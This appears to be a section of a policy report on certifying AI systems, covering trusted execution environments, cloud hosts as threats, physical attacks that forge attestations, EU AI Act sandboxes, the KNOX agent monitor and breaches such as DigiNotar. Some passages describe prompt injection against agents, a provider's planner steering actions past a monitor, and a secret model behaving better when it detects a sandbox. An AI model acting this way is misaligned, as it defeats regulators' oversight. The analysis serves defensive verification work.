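Akkus and Rimac's set-up combines an Intel TEE that signs the certificates, an AMD TEE that runs the tests and an Nvidia GPU. The certificate relies on all three, so adding vendors in this way, unlike running the test several times, increases the risk to integrity as well as to confidentiality.

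A TEE gives the most protection against a host when a different company makes the hardware because, as Trask and colleagues explain, the two companies would have to collude to read the data or fake a result. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both supplies Nitro and owns the machines, so the parties still have to trust the host. The Gemini pilot used chips from Intel and Nvidia, but Google owned the model and the data centre. Google also ran the service that signed and verified the attestation, which Trask and colleagues list among the points to improve.

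## The cloud host and the limits of confidential computing

Confidential computing is the industry's name for running programs inside TEEs. Today's commercial TEEs protect against the host's software, but not against everyone who can open the server. This gap is serious mainly when the host has a stake in a test's result, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, where it both built and hosted the AI.

### MITRE's threat model

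Annex C of MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) treats the host as an attacker. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, designed the framework for customers who want to keep checking a rented TEE while it runs. The annex is a draft for public review, and MITRE has not yet tested the annex's defences on a working system.

It lists six adversaries:

- the host's operator, meaning a dishonest employee or an intruder with the same access
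- a neighbour, meaning another customer with a program on the same physical machine
- an insider at the customer's own company who abuses the right to deploy software
- an outside attacker who comes in over the network
- a state-backed group that targets industrial plants
- a verification service, run by the host or the chip maker, that is hostile or has fallen under someone else's control

MITRE assumes an attacker who fully controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the disks. Such an attacker can stop and restart virtual machines, read any unencrypted memory outside the TEE, and interfere with data entering or leaving it. They cannot take a processor apart, break modern encryption or forge the chip's signatures.

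For the AI system that ranks emergency patients, MITRE's main threats would look like this:

| Threat | Possible effect | MITRE's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted firmware that loads before the operating system | The monitor runs on a base the host controls | Compare start-up hashes with approved values |
| Return to an older software version | A repaired weakness opens again | Require a minimum version |
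| Swap of a program after the chip has hashed it | The hospital gets answers from unapproved software | Tie the approved hash to the encrypted connection |
| Relay through another machine | The host reads patient data on its way to a genuine TEE | Tie the connection's key to the TEE's attestation |
| Replay of old reports | The regulator sees a healthy system during an attack | Put sequence numbers or fresh random numbers in each report |
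| False verdict from a verification service | An unapproved machine passes | Accept only evidence signed by the chip itself |

The last defence is each customer's choice of whose verdicts to accept, which customers declare under MITRE's scheme. Customers who accept verdicts from the host's verification service are choosing to trust the host. The testers in the Gemini pilot were trusting Google in this way, because it ran the service.

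MITRE excludes attacks on availability, newly discovered side channels and bugs in the customer's own program. It also excludes attacks that change a value in memory without running new code. In the hospital's system, such an attack could raise the threshold at which a patient counts as urgent, and every hash would still match.

MITRE excludes physical attacks and leaves them to the host's own security controls, although the first adversary on its list is a dishonest employee of the host. It therefore treats the host as an adversary in software but relies on it for physical security.

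MITRE protects a customer from its host, so it generally accepts the customer's own policy as the true description of how the application should behave. A certifier would also have to change this assumption, because the customer in a certification system is the AI provider, which may be the party that cheats. If the provider writes the list of approved hashes, the framework will confirm only that the provider is running what it chose. The certifier therefore needs to control the list. MITRE already does something similar for operating systems, where the software vendor's approved values override the customer's so that an insider cannot approve a corrupted operating system.

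### What other designs trust the host to do

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides trust by role. The company that runs the machines has to keep them available and start the software correctly, but it should never see unencrypted weights, keys or working memory. A separate authority releases the key to the weights only after an attestation matches the agreed values. A certifier could act as this authority and release the key only to the approved version, but it would then have another valuable secret to guard. NVIDIA warns that the design does not protect against a malicious software image supplied by the model's owner, a corrupt administrator at the key authority, side channels or physical attack.

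*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, assumes less trust. In its threat model, an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, and the model's owner, the user and the host each regard the other two as threats. The host must still guarantee that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key and that the hardware measures software correctly. The paper classes physical attacks as "systemic" risks, which come with the underlying technology and which a designer may partly declare out of scope. But it also cites RAND's advice that the most dangerous models need TEEs with protection against physical attacks, which current vendors do not fully offer.

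Another gap is that an attestation shows what code is running but not where, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud*. An operator could keep a genuine server at home, with unlimited time to tamper with it, and customers would receive the same evidence as from a guarded data centre. *Proof of Cloud* therefore adds a second signature from a security chip that the host has certified as part of its own data centre, and the verifier checks that both signatures describe the same machine.

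| Design | What the host must not control or see | What the host is trusted for | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | The protected program and its data | Physical security | Out of scope |
| NVIDIA | Weights, keys, working memory | Availability and correct launch | Not covered |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Weights and user data | Sound signing keys and measurements | A systemic risk, possibly out of scope |
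| Rezabek and colleagues | The protected program and its data | Physical security and honest certificates for its security chips | Ruled out by trust in the host |

Rezabek and colleagues trust the host's data centre because they treat the host as a disinterested third party. They argue that a host would lose far more in reputation and revenue by tampering with servers than it could gain. This argument works as long as the host is disinterested. As with fines, the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. If exposure would cost a host $20 billion but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is $20 million. A disinterested host would rarely gain that much by falsifying one customer's test, but a host waiting for a certificate for its own main product might.

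Their evidence is also weaker in an ordinary managed cloud service, where the host runs a software version of the security chip and issues its certificate. It is stronger when a customer rents a whole server with a physical security chip. They built a prototype for that case on Google's servers with Intel processors. AMD's current technology lacks some measurements the method needs.

### The physical attacks of 2025

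In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that defeated commercial TEEs. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Both work on servers with an older type of memory. In October, the American group published TEE.fail, which works on the newer type and so affects the latest Intel and AMD products.

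All three attacks undermined the assumption that encrypting a server's memory protects it from someone who can reach the hardware. According to Intel, Battering RAM let the attacker read and change memory that Intel's technology was supposed to protect. KU Leuven emphasises that limited physical access was enough. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000, which a single employee could afford.

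The damage to attestation was worse than the loss of data on one machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Someone who holds such a key can sign a statement that approved code is running in a TEE when it is running elsewhere or not at all. Requiring a minimum software version, MITRE's defence against known flaws, does not help if the latest version is vulnerable. If somebody built Attestable Audits on the affected chips, a forged record could pass all five of the hospital's checks.

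The attack also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, according to the researchers quoted in SecurityWeek, because that attestation relies on a TEE in the computer's main processor. An attacker could then run an AI model without TEE protection and still present evidence that the protection was in place.

The vendors did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Both positions are consistent with what the companies had promised, but a certifier that read "protected from the host" in a brochure might have expected protection against these attacks too.

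TEE.fail takes three minutes but also requires control of the core of the server's operating system, according to a report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). A remote hacker lacks the physical access and a visiting repair worker normally lacks the software access, but the host can have both.

### Four positions of a host

SFAIR treats the cloud provider as one threat actor, but the likely harm depends on who at the host is acting and why.

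| Position | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host with one bad employee | Theft of weights or test questions from machines within the employee's reach | Forged attestations made with a stolen key | Loss of a few machines |
| Host that someone has broken into | Theft of encrypted weights, and of readable ones if the host holds the key | False verdicts from the host's verification service | Loss of many customers' systems at once |
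| Host that competes with the provider | Theft of a rival's weights, or a view of how busy its product is | Unfair test results for the rival | Slow service or refusal of capacity |
| Host that a government compels | Secret handover of weights or patient data | Passing verdicts for machines that should fail | A forced shutdown, or continued operation after revocation |

Leaving physical security to the host makes the most sense when the host is honest, because it then wants to catch any dishonest employee. It can give different people access to the server room and control of the operating system, and record who opens which machine. TEE.fail needs both kinds of access, so it would then require two employees to work together.

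TEEs help most against an intruder who has taken over the host's software remotely. The remaining weak points are mainly outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key to the weights is in the host's own key-management service, anyone who takes over the provider's account with the host can change the access rules and decrypt the model. Moving the key to the provider's own machine removes that danger, but the provider then has to build and protect its own key service. Keeping the key inside the TEE is safest but hard to engineer. Wherever the key is, a thief can copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them. An old TEE program with a known flaw is also a danger if it is still allowed to request the key.

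A cloud host that competes with its customer can do harm without defeating any protection. Its billing records show roughly how much computing the rival's product uses. It can also starve the rival's virtual machine of processor time, which MITRE puts out of scope as an attack on availability. But SFAIR gives marks for answering within a time limit, so a slow machine could unfairly lower the rival's score even though no file had changed. The certifier could detect this by recording the machine's speed during each test and repeating doubtful tests at another host.

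Governments can compel hosts under existing law. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence work, and American orders in 2022 for access to between 42,000 and 43,996 Microsoft accounts. The proposal suggests confidential computing as a defence, on the reasoning that a host cannot hand over data it cannot read. This works well against a demand for stored files, but less well if officials can demand the server itself. A host's concern for its reputation offers little protection when the host has no choice. Running the same test at hosts in two countries would make it harder for one government to falsify the result, but would give a second government a chance to take the secrets.

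### Hosts that run their own or a partner's AI

Usually the provider and the host check each other. The provider wants its weights kept secret, and the host has no reason to help the provider pass certification. This check disappears when both are one company, or when the host has invested in the provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites Google as a company that builds data centres for its own AI, and also names Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. It warns of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both sides profit when the AI advances quickly.

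Physical access becomes a central question when a host tests its own AI, because the company that would gain from a false certificate also owns the servers, employs the people who maintain them and controls access to the building. Volkswagen controlled the software in the cars it submitted for certification, but someone else owned the laboratory. If the threat model excludes physical attacks, it excludes the ones that such a host is best placed to carry out. *Proof of Cloud* does not help here, because its extra signature would confirm that the test ran in the data centre of the company under suspicion.

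For the test itself, the provider can solve this problem fairly simply by loading its encrypted model into a TEE at an unrelated host or on a machine in the certifier's building. It would still have to trust the other party's physical security, so a provider with very valuable weights may refuse. In that case, the certifier could send staff to the provider's data centre to inspect the server and watch it until the test is over.

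Deployment is harder because the AI may run for years on thousands of machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, and compares this standard to nuclear inspection, which also aims to reveal cheating. For a certifier, this could mean sealed servers and surprise visits to a random sample of them. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem, since a host cannot fake one by opening a server, but the provider would have to accept the extra computation they require.

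### The host as the regulator's helper

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes making hosts assist with regulation, which would give them a say in whether certified systems run. A host might check that a customer's AI has the certificate it needs and refuse to run a system without one. Hosts can do this quickly because they already identify their customers, measure their use and cut off those who do not pay.

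A cloud host's records could also fill a gap in attestation. An attestation describes only the TEE that produced it, so it can't reveal an unregistered model on another server. The host's billing and power data cover every machine the customer rents. If a provider secretly switched to a much smaller model, its computing use per request would probably fall, and the host could notice. This evidence is indirect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports classifiers that recognised AI training from this kind of data with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work.

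Cloud hosts have a conflict of interest when reporting on their customers. A host that reports a violation may lose a large customer, and if it owns part of that customer, it also reduces the value of its own investment. If the customer is a rival, the host is tempted instead to report too readily and cut off service too soon. The regulator should therefore treat a host's report as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and leave any decision to revoke a certificate to someone without a stake in the outcome. *Governing Through the Cloud* says hosts would need oversight too, and suggests spot checks, whistleblower protection and possibly licences. It also discusses rules to keep hosts sufficiently independent of AI companies they have close ties with, or limits on the partnerships themselves.

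Confidential computing also makes the helper's job harder, because a TEE that works as intended prevents the host from seeing which model is running or what it is doing. The customer could let the TEE sign a statement about one fact, such as the model's hash, and keep everything else secret. The regulator can read that statement directly. The host would then only have to count machines and cut off those that cannot produce a valid statement. This arrangement is also safer if the host is a competitor.

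### Protecting many GPUs at once

Until recently, the size of the largest models was a strong argument against relying on TEEs. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced confidential computing that protects a whole rack of its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, with availability from partners due to begin in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described confidential computing on GPUs as limited to one GPU at a time, but that description came from an earlier source and is out of date.

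NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected area that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. The company says its confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed. If customers see similar results, neither model size nor speed will be much of an obstacle to testing a large model in a TEE.

Verification at this scale is still difficult. One challenge listed in an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June was attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system. The certifier needs sound evidence for each component and must know that all the components belong to the same rack. A larger protected area also gives a hostile host more hardware to tamper with, and NVIDIA's threat model still excludes physical attack.

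### The argument over TEEs for AI governance

Supporters can point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent out machines with TEEs. *Beyond Training* estimates that AI services could offer attested answers within about two to three years, and concludes that product decisions rather than missing technology are holding them back. A regulator could therefore require attestation and expect companies to comply. TEEs are also much faster than zero-knowledge proofs.

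Critics reply that TEEs move trust from the host to the chip maker. Outsiders can rebuild a TEE's published software and compare hashes, but they cannot check a processor this way, so a certifier has to trust that the chip follows its published design and that the manufacturer has kept the signing keys safe. MITRE admits that its framework cannot detect forged measurements if the hardware producing them is compromised. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's older SGX technology. If a built-in encryption method becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

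Samar Ansari's papers *Beyond Training* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* give each side some support. The later paper rates attested AI services as nearly ready, while the earlier one finds that TEEs on AI chips still need research before they are good enough for governance. The ratings differ largely because of the assumed opponent. *Beyond Training* finds none of its 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself, which is a harder opponent than a company that mostly obeys the law.

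The case for TEEs is strong for the hospital's AI system on an unrelated host. The likely attackers are an intruder, a dishonest employee or the provider, and the alternative is often to trust the host's account of what is running. The case is much weaker for a host's own AI or for an agreement between rival states, where the inspected party has the hardware and has both the time and the motive to tamper with it.

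More openness would help in both situations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its software. An open design lets outsiders look for mistakes, although they would still have to verify that the factory followed the design. Chip makers could also give access to auditors who are bound to secrecy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon as a precedent, since it had an outside security firm examine its claim that its staff cannot get into customers' protected machines.

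A certifier that accepts TEEs also needs a plan for a stolen signing key. It cannot tell attestations forged with the key from genuine ones by checking signatures, so it would have to stop accepting the key, estimate the earliest date the theft could have happened, and repeat every test since then that relied on the key.

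## The EU's regulatory sandboxes and the KNOX prototype

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) creates a certification system. It determines who assesses a risky AI system, what the provider must hand over, and how the recipients must protect it. It also requires every member state to offer a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment where a provider can test an AI system before putting it on the market. Duddu and colleagues used these rules as the specification for KNOX, their prototype sandbox.

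### Who assesses high-risk systems

The Act's strictest safety duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and biometric identification. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended text, the type of system determines who assesses it.

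| Type of system | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Annex I product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under existing law: a notified body or, in some cases, the manufacturer |
| Biometric system in Annex III | A notified body, where the Act requires outside assessment |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | The provider itself |
| Biometric system that needs outside assessment and runs on the provider's own general-purpose model, or belongs to a very large online platform | The European Commission's AI Office, through a notified body |

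A notified body is a testing organisation that a national authority has approved. If the hospital's patient-ranking system is legally a medical device, its provider follows the procedure for medical devices, even if Annex III also lists that use.

These rules leave the provider with a lot of influence. The provider of a recruitment system certifies the system itself, so the main protection against a false result is inspection after release. When the AI Office sends in a notified body, the provider pays that body directly. If the Commission notices that a body is doing the work badly, it can immediately take the work away.

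### Which duties apply in December 2026

Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Authorities' powers of access (Article 74) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Confidentiality (Article 78) | Already applies |
| National sandboxes must be running | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
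| Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* gives the first date. Authorities can therefore already inspect high-risk systems, but providers do not yet have to meet the requirements for those systems. An authority may demand source code only to assess compliance with those requirements, so it would struggle to justify a demand before December 2027.

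A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin remains exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to describe every update as minor. If a company retrains a recruitment system in 2028 and calls this maintenance, an authority without a hash of the earlier version will struggle to prove otherwise.

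### What authorities can demand

The provider has to produce much of the evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV require a risk management system, data quality controls, detailed technical documentation and automatic records of the system's operation. Providers must also plan for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company that builds on another firm's closed model is responsible for the finished system but may be unable to get the technical information it needs, so even an honest provider can give an assessor an incomplete file.

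The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on the market, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant to their tasks. They can also obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have not been enough.

The amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union give the AI Office further powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and appoint outside experts to help. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

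### The secrets that authorities hold

These powers give public authorities access to valuable material. A market surveillance authority may hold design documents, source code and training data, which for a medical system could include patient records. A notified body learns about faults before the provider has fixed them, and a sandbox authority sees products that competitors do not know exist. Article 74 does not mention model weights, but the AI Office's power to order access to a system might cover them, so it is safer to assume that assessors will sometimes hold weights too.

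Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain copies of documents through the market surveillance authority. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. An attacker can then target whichever recipient has the weakest security.

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act, including notified bodies, to protect trade secrets and source code, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must take adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and must delete data they no longer need. The European Commission's *Recital 167* bases this duty on authorities' need to work together in trust. Member states must also give their authorities adequate staff, money and cybersecurity, as the law firm CMS explains.

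"Adequate" can be interpreted in many ways. Since regulators have suffered breaches, the limits on collection and storage may protect providers better than a general duty to be secure. A regulator that uses a design like SFAIR could argue that it needs its copy of the approved system for as long as the certificate lasts. Afterwards it should delete the copy, but it could keep a hash to settle later disputes about which version it examined.

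### Sandboxes and exit reports

Under Article 57, the provider and the authority agree on a plan and test the system for a limited time before release, sometimes in real-world conditions. The authority then supplies written proof of what took place and an exit report with the results. The Act only requires member states to provide a sandbox, although Duddu and colleagues write that regulations require companies to run their models in one. A favourable exit report could impress an assessor or a customer even though it is not a certificate, which gives people a reason to forge one.

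Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has prepared by simulating a sandbox, which it describes in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. A country can also join an existing sandbox if that gives it equivalent coverage, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. Sharing a sandbox saves money, but it puts several countries' unreleased products in one place.

Funding is a concern for the sandboxes. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of sandboxes. Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) also finds that member states face considerable challenges in building capacity. An authority that cannot hire enough AI specialists will probably struggle to hire security specialists too.

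### From the Act to four requirements

The Act does not say how a sandbox should work technically. Duddu and colleagues derive four requirements from it.

| Requirement | Basis in the law | What KNOX should do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Sandboxes must improve legal certainty and have appropriate safeguards | Check an AI system's actions against the law and its intended task |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 | Hide the model weights from regulators |
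| Attestability | Written proof, exit reports and cooperation across borders | Produce a record that several regulators can check for tampering |
| Scalability | Connected AI systems count as one system | Handle several tasks and several AI agents |

Some of these requirements are only loosely derived from the Act. For example, the Act has the authority give written proof to the provider, whereas in KNOX the provider's machine gives proof to the authority. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this indirectly when they write that the law "suggests" tamper-resistant evidence. Requiring such evidence is still sensible, because an authority needs to know what happened on somebody else's computer before it signs a report about it.

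### How KNOX records an agent's actions

KNOX is mainly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools such as e-mail. It runs the models and the checks inside TEEs and works as follows:

1. A planner model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls needed, in order.
2. KNOX turns this plan into a manifest, which also states the applicable laws, the operating-system functions that the tools may use, and when to stop.
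3. An executor model carries out the task. It may read web pages or messages in which an attacker has hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection.
4. A monitor compares each proposed action with the manifest and blocks any that do not match. For disclosures of personal data, it asks another model, the judge, whether the law allows them.
5. KNOX records every action and verdict.

The judge's verdict depends on who is sending what, about whom, to whom and on what basis. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, a different legal provision would apply and the verdict would change.

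A chain of hashes protects the order and content of the record. For each new entry *i*, KNOX computes

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

where *c*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous value in the chain, *s*ᵢ is the entry's sequence number, *m*ᵢ is the hash of its content, and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. If someone deletes the third of ten entries, the final value no longer matches. The TEE signs the final value, together with a second hash that covers how the entries connect when several agents work at once.

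Regulators in Germany and Spain could therefore check the same file separately, without trusting the provider or each other. They would verify the hardware signatures, recompute the chain, and check that the model's hash matches that of the claimed model. They would also confirm that every permitted action was in the manifest and that no agent's part of the record was missing.

The chain protects a record only if the record survives. KNOX discards the run if the whole process crashes, or if the machine's operator pauses or kills it. A provider that saw a test going badly could therefore stop the machine and blame a fault. As with Attestable Audits, the regulator should log the start of each run and count a missing result as a fail.

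### What the tests measured

Duddu and colleagues ran KNOX on an Intel processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) and an Nvidia H100 GPU. They simulated 40 applications, including Gmail and Slack, with 333 tools that returned placeholder responses. The executors were three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the workloads ranged from one agent with one task to six agents with six tasks.

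KNOX blocked every unauthorised tool call and every action that should have triggered a stop, and it allowed all legitimate ones. This was expected because the monitor uses exact rules for both. System calls, which are requests to the operating system, were harder to control because a compromised tool can make them without the monitor detecting them. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, and adding the operating system's own restrictions raised this to 100%.

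The regulator cannot confirm from the hardware signature alone that those restrictions were switched on. Duddu and colleagues admit this and leave a fix to future work, but later write that regulators can confirm offline that the operating system enforced the restrictions.

The judge made mistakes when applying European data protection law (GDPR) and American health privacy law (HIPAA) to a pool of 75 lawful and 75 unlawful cases.

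| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, the monitor failed to stop almost one in five unlawful disclosures, although the paper's summary of these results says it "prevents any deviation across all models and workloads". Duddu and colleagues counted only cases where the executor sent protected data, so some of the percentages may be based on few examples.

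KNOX's reported overhead is under 1%. The highest figure for any one type of check was 0.699%, and all the checks together added at most 0.419%. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks. With overheads of 7% for the TEE and 0.7% for KNOX, an hour's work would take about 65 minutes. The figures also exclude the time spent running any model, so the judge's computing time probably counts as part of the baseline. Even so, the slowdown should be acceptable for a sandbox test.

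### The threat model and secret models

In KNOX's threat model, an attacker can plant malicious instructions in material that the executor reads. Duddu and colleagues also distrust the server's operating system and hypervisor. They trust Intel and Nvidia, exclude physical attacks, and acknowledge that side channels could still leak secrets. They write that KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers defend against the recent attacks on memory, but AMD has said it plans no such defence.

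The KNOX paper treats the developer inconsistently. It criticises earlier work for requiring regulators to trust the developer, who may be malicious, but in its own threat model the planner and executor are standard open models from trusted public sources. This is a reasonable way to test protection against prompt injection, but a provider that enters a sandbox will often bring its own secret model.

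A secret model would make the hash less informative. A regulator can download an open model and compute its hash independently. For a secret model, the hash shows only that the provider used the same file each time, so the regulator has to test the model to learn what it does. The model may also detect that it is in the sandbox and behave better there than elsewhere.

The planner is a bigger problem because the monitor treats its plan as correct. Suppose a provider trained its planner to book hospital patients into a clinic that the provider owns. The executor would follow the plan exactly, and the monitor would approve every step. The judge might not flag the bookings either, since it checks only for unlawful disclosures of data. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve a system if KNOX blocks few enough of its actions, but KNOX might not block any of this system's actions.

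A regulator could supply its own planner and judge and use the provider's model only as the executor. It could then trust the plan, but it would not be testing the provider's complete product. The monitor would also block the executor from doing the task in a different but harmless way. Duddu and colleagues accept such blocks in a sandbox. Their simulated tools returned placeholder responses, so the tests are weak evidence of how often an agent would need to change its plan in response to real information.

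If these problems can be solved, KNOX could reduce what authorities need to collect. They may demand source code only when other checks are insufficient, so reliable test records would make such demands less common. KNOX hides the weights from regulators, but its records show them the agent's tool calls and the results, which in a hospital could include patients' names and diagnoses. Each regulator that receives a copy of the records has to protect it under Article 78.

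## Outside attackers against certifiers and regulators

Outsiders have already broken into organisations that do work similar to an AI certifier's. In 2011 an intruder issued false website certificates in the name of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that browsers trusted. In 2020 attackers took vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU. In 2024 someone broke into a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) system that held security assessments of chemical plants.

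| | DigiNotar, 2011 | EMA, 2020 | CISA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker and aim | Someone in Iran, to spy on Iranian internet users | Unknown, apparently to weaken trust in vaccines | Unknown, possibly to learn the plants' weaknesses |
| Asset reached | Certificate servers and active signing keys | Companies' submissions and internal e-mail | Security assessments, site plans and user accounts |
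| Confidentiality | Google accounts and e-mail exposed | Documents leaked online | Possible exposure, no evidence of theft |
| Integrity | At least 531 false certificates, altered logs | Misleading compilations of genuine e-mails | No reported harm |
| Availability | Hurried replacement of government certificates | No delay to approvals | Two systems taken offline |
| Repair | Withdrawal of trust, move to other suppliers | Public statements about the alterations | Shutdown, warnings to those affected |

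### False certificates from DigiNotar

A website certificate ties a site's name to a public key. Before a browser shows the padlock for google.com, it checks that an issuer it trusts has signed the site's certificate. With a false certificate for google.com, an attacker who can redirect a user's traffic can pose as Google and read the user's password while the browser still shows the padlock.

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reported on the breach for the Dutch interior ministry. They found that the intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when an automatic check that had stopped working came back into service and found certificates with no matching office records. (A government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house,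 had given the date as 19 June.)

DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities about the intrusion, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company revoked the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites, and on 4 August someone began using it on a large scale. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, seven weeks after the intruder had created it.

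By then DigiNotar's server had confirmed the certificate as valid 654,313 times, in reply to requests from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, for names that included Skype, Facebook and the CIA, but there may have been more. DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. The software could probably also produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. After that, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, even those that DigiNotar had issued properly.

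Several traces led to Iran, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder apparently wanted to spy on a large number of people there. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case summary from a cyber defence centre in Estonia, reports that a hacker who claimed responsibility gave a different motive, revenge on the Dutch government for failing to prevent the Srebrenica genocide. The evidence of state involvement is circumstantial. The attack affected users of 143 networks, which might suggest a state, but the redirection method that Hoogstraaten and colleagues consider most likely does not require network operators to cooperate.

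The same kind of access to an AI certifier would let an intruder sign a certificate for an untested patient-ranking system. Hospitals' software would accept the certificate because the signature would be genuine.

DigiNotar's handling of its signing keys suggests that certifiers can defend against intruders by keeping keys inactive when they aren't needed. DigiNotar kept its keys in a separate hardware device, and employees activated them with smartcards, so an intruder who controlled a certificate server still needed an active key to sign certificates. Some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which shows that their keys were active at the time. But the smartcard for certificates used in retail payments reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, and if its key was inactive, the intruder could not have used that key, even with full control of the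 server.

An AI certifier would sign far fewer certificates than DigiNotar did, so it could leave its key inactive between signings and require two employees to activate it. It should sign routine documents, such as revocation lists, with a different key.

Outside audits did not prevent the DigiNotar breach. ENISA notes that an independent auditor examined the company every year, yet investigators found no antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging. An accredited AI certifier could have the same weaknesses. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend regular penetration tests by rotating teams, and a separate logging server that receives data over a one-way connection. An intruder on the certificate server could then add misleading log entries but not erase old ones.

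### The cost of withdrawing trust

DigiNotar also supplied certificates for DigiD, the login Dutch citizens use for government services, and for notaries and bailiffs. On 3 September 2011 the government publicly withdrew its trust in the company and took over its operations. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, told parliament that tens of thousands of certificates were in doubt, many of them used by the state. In his answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Verhoeven (D66)* (2011), he warned that browsers might reject safe government sites during the changeover and that criminals could set up convincing copies. By 13 September the government had seen no sign of such copies in the Netherlands, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Elissen, Hernandez en Kortenoeven (allen PVV)* (2011).

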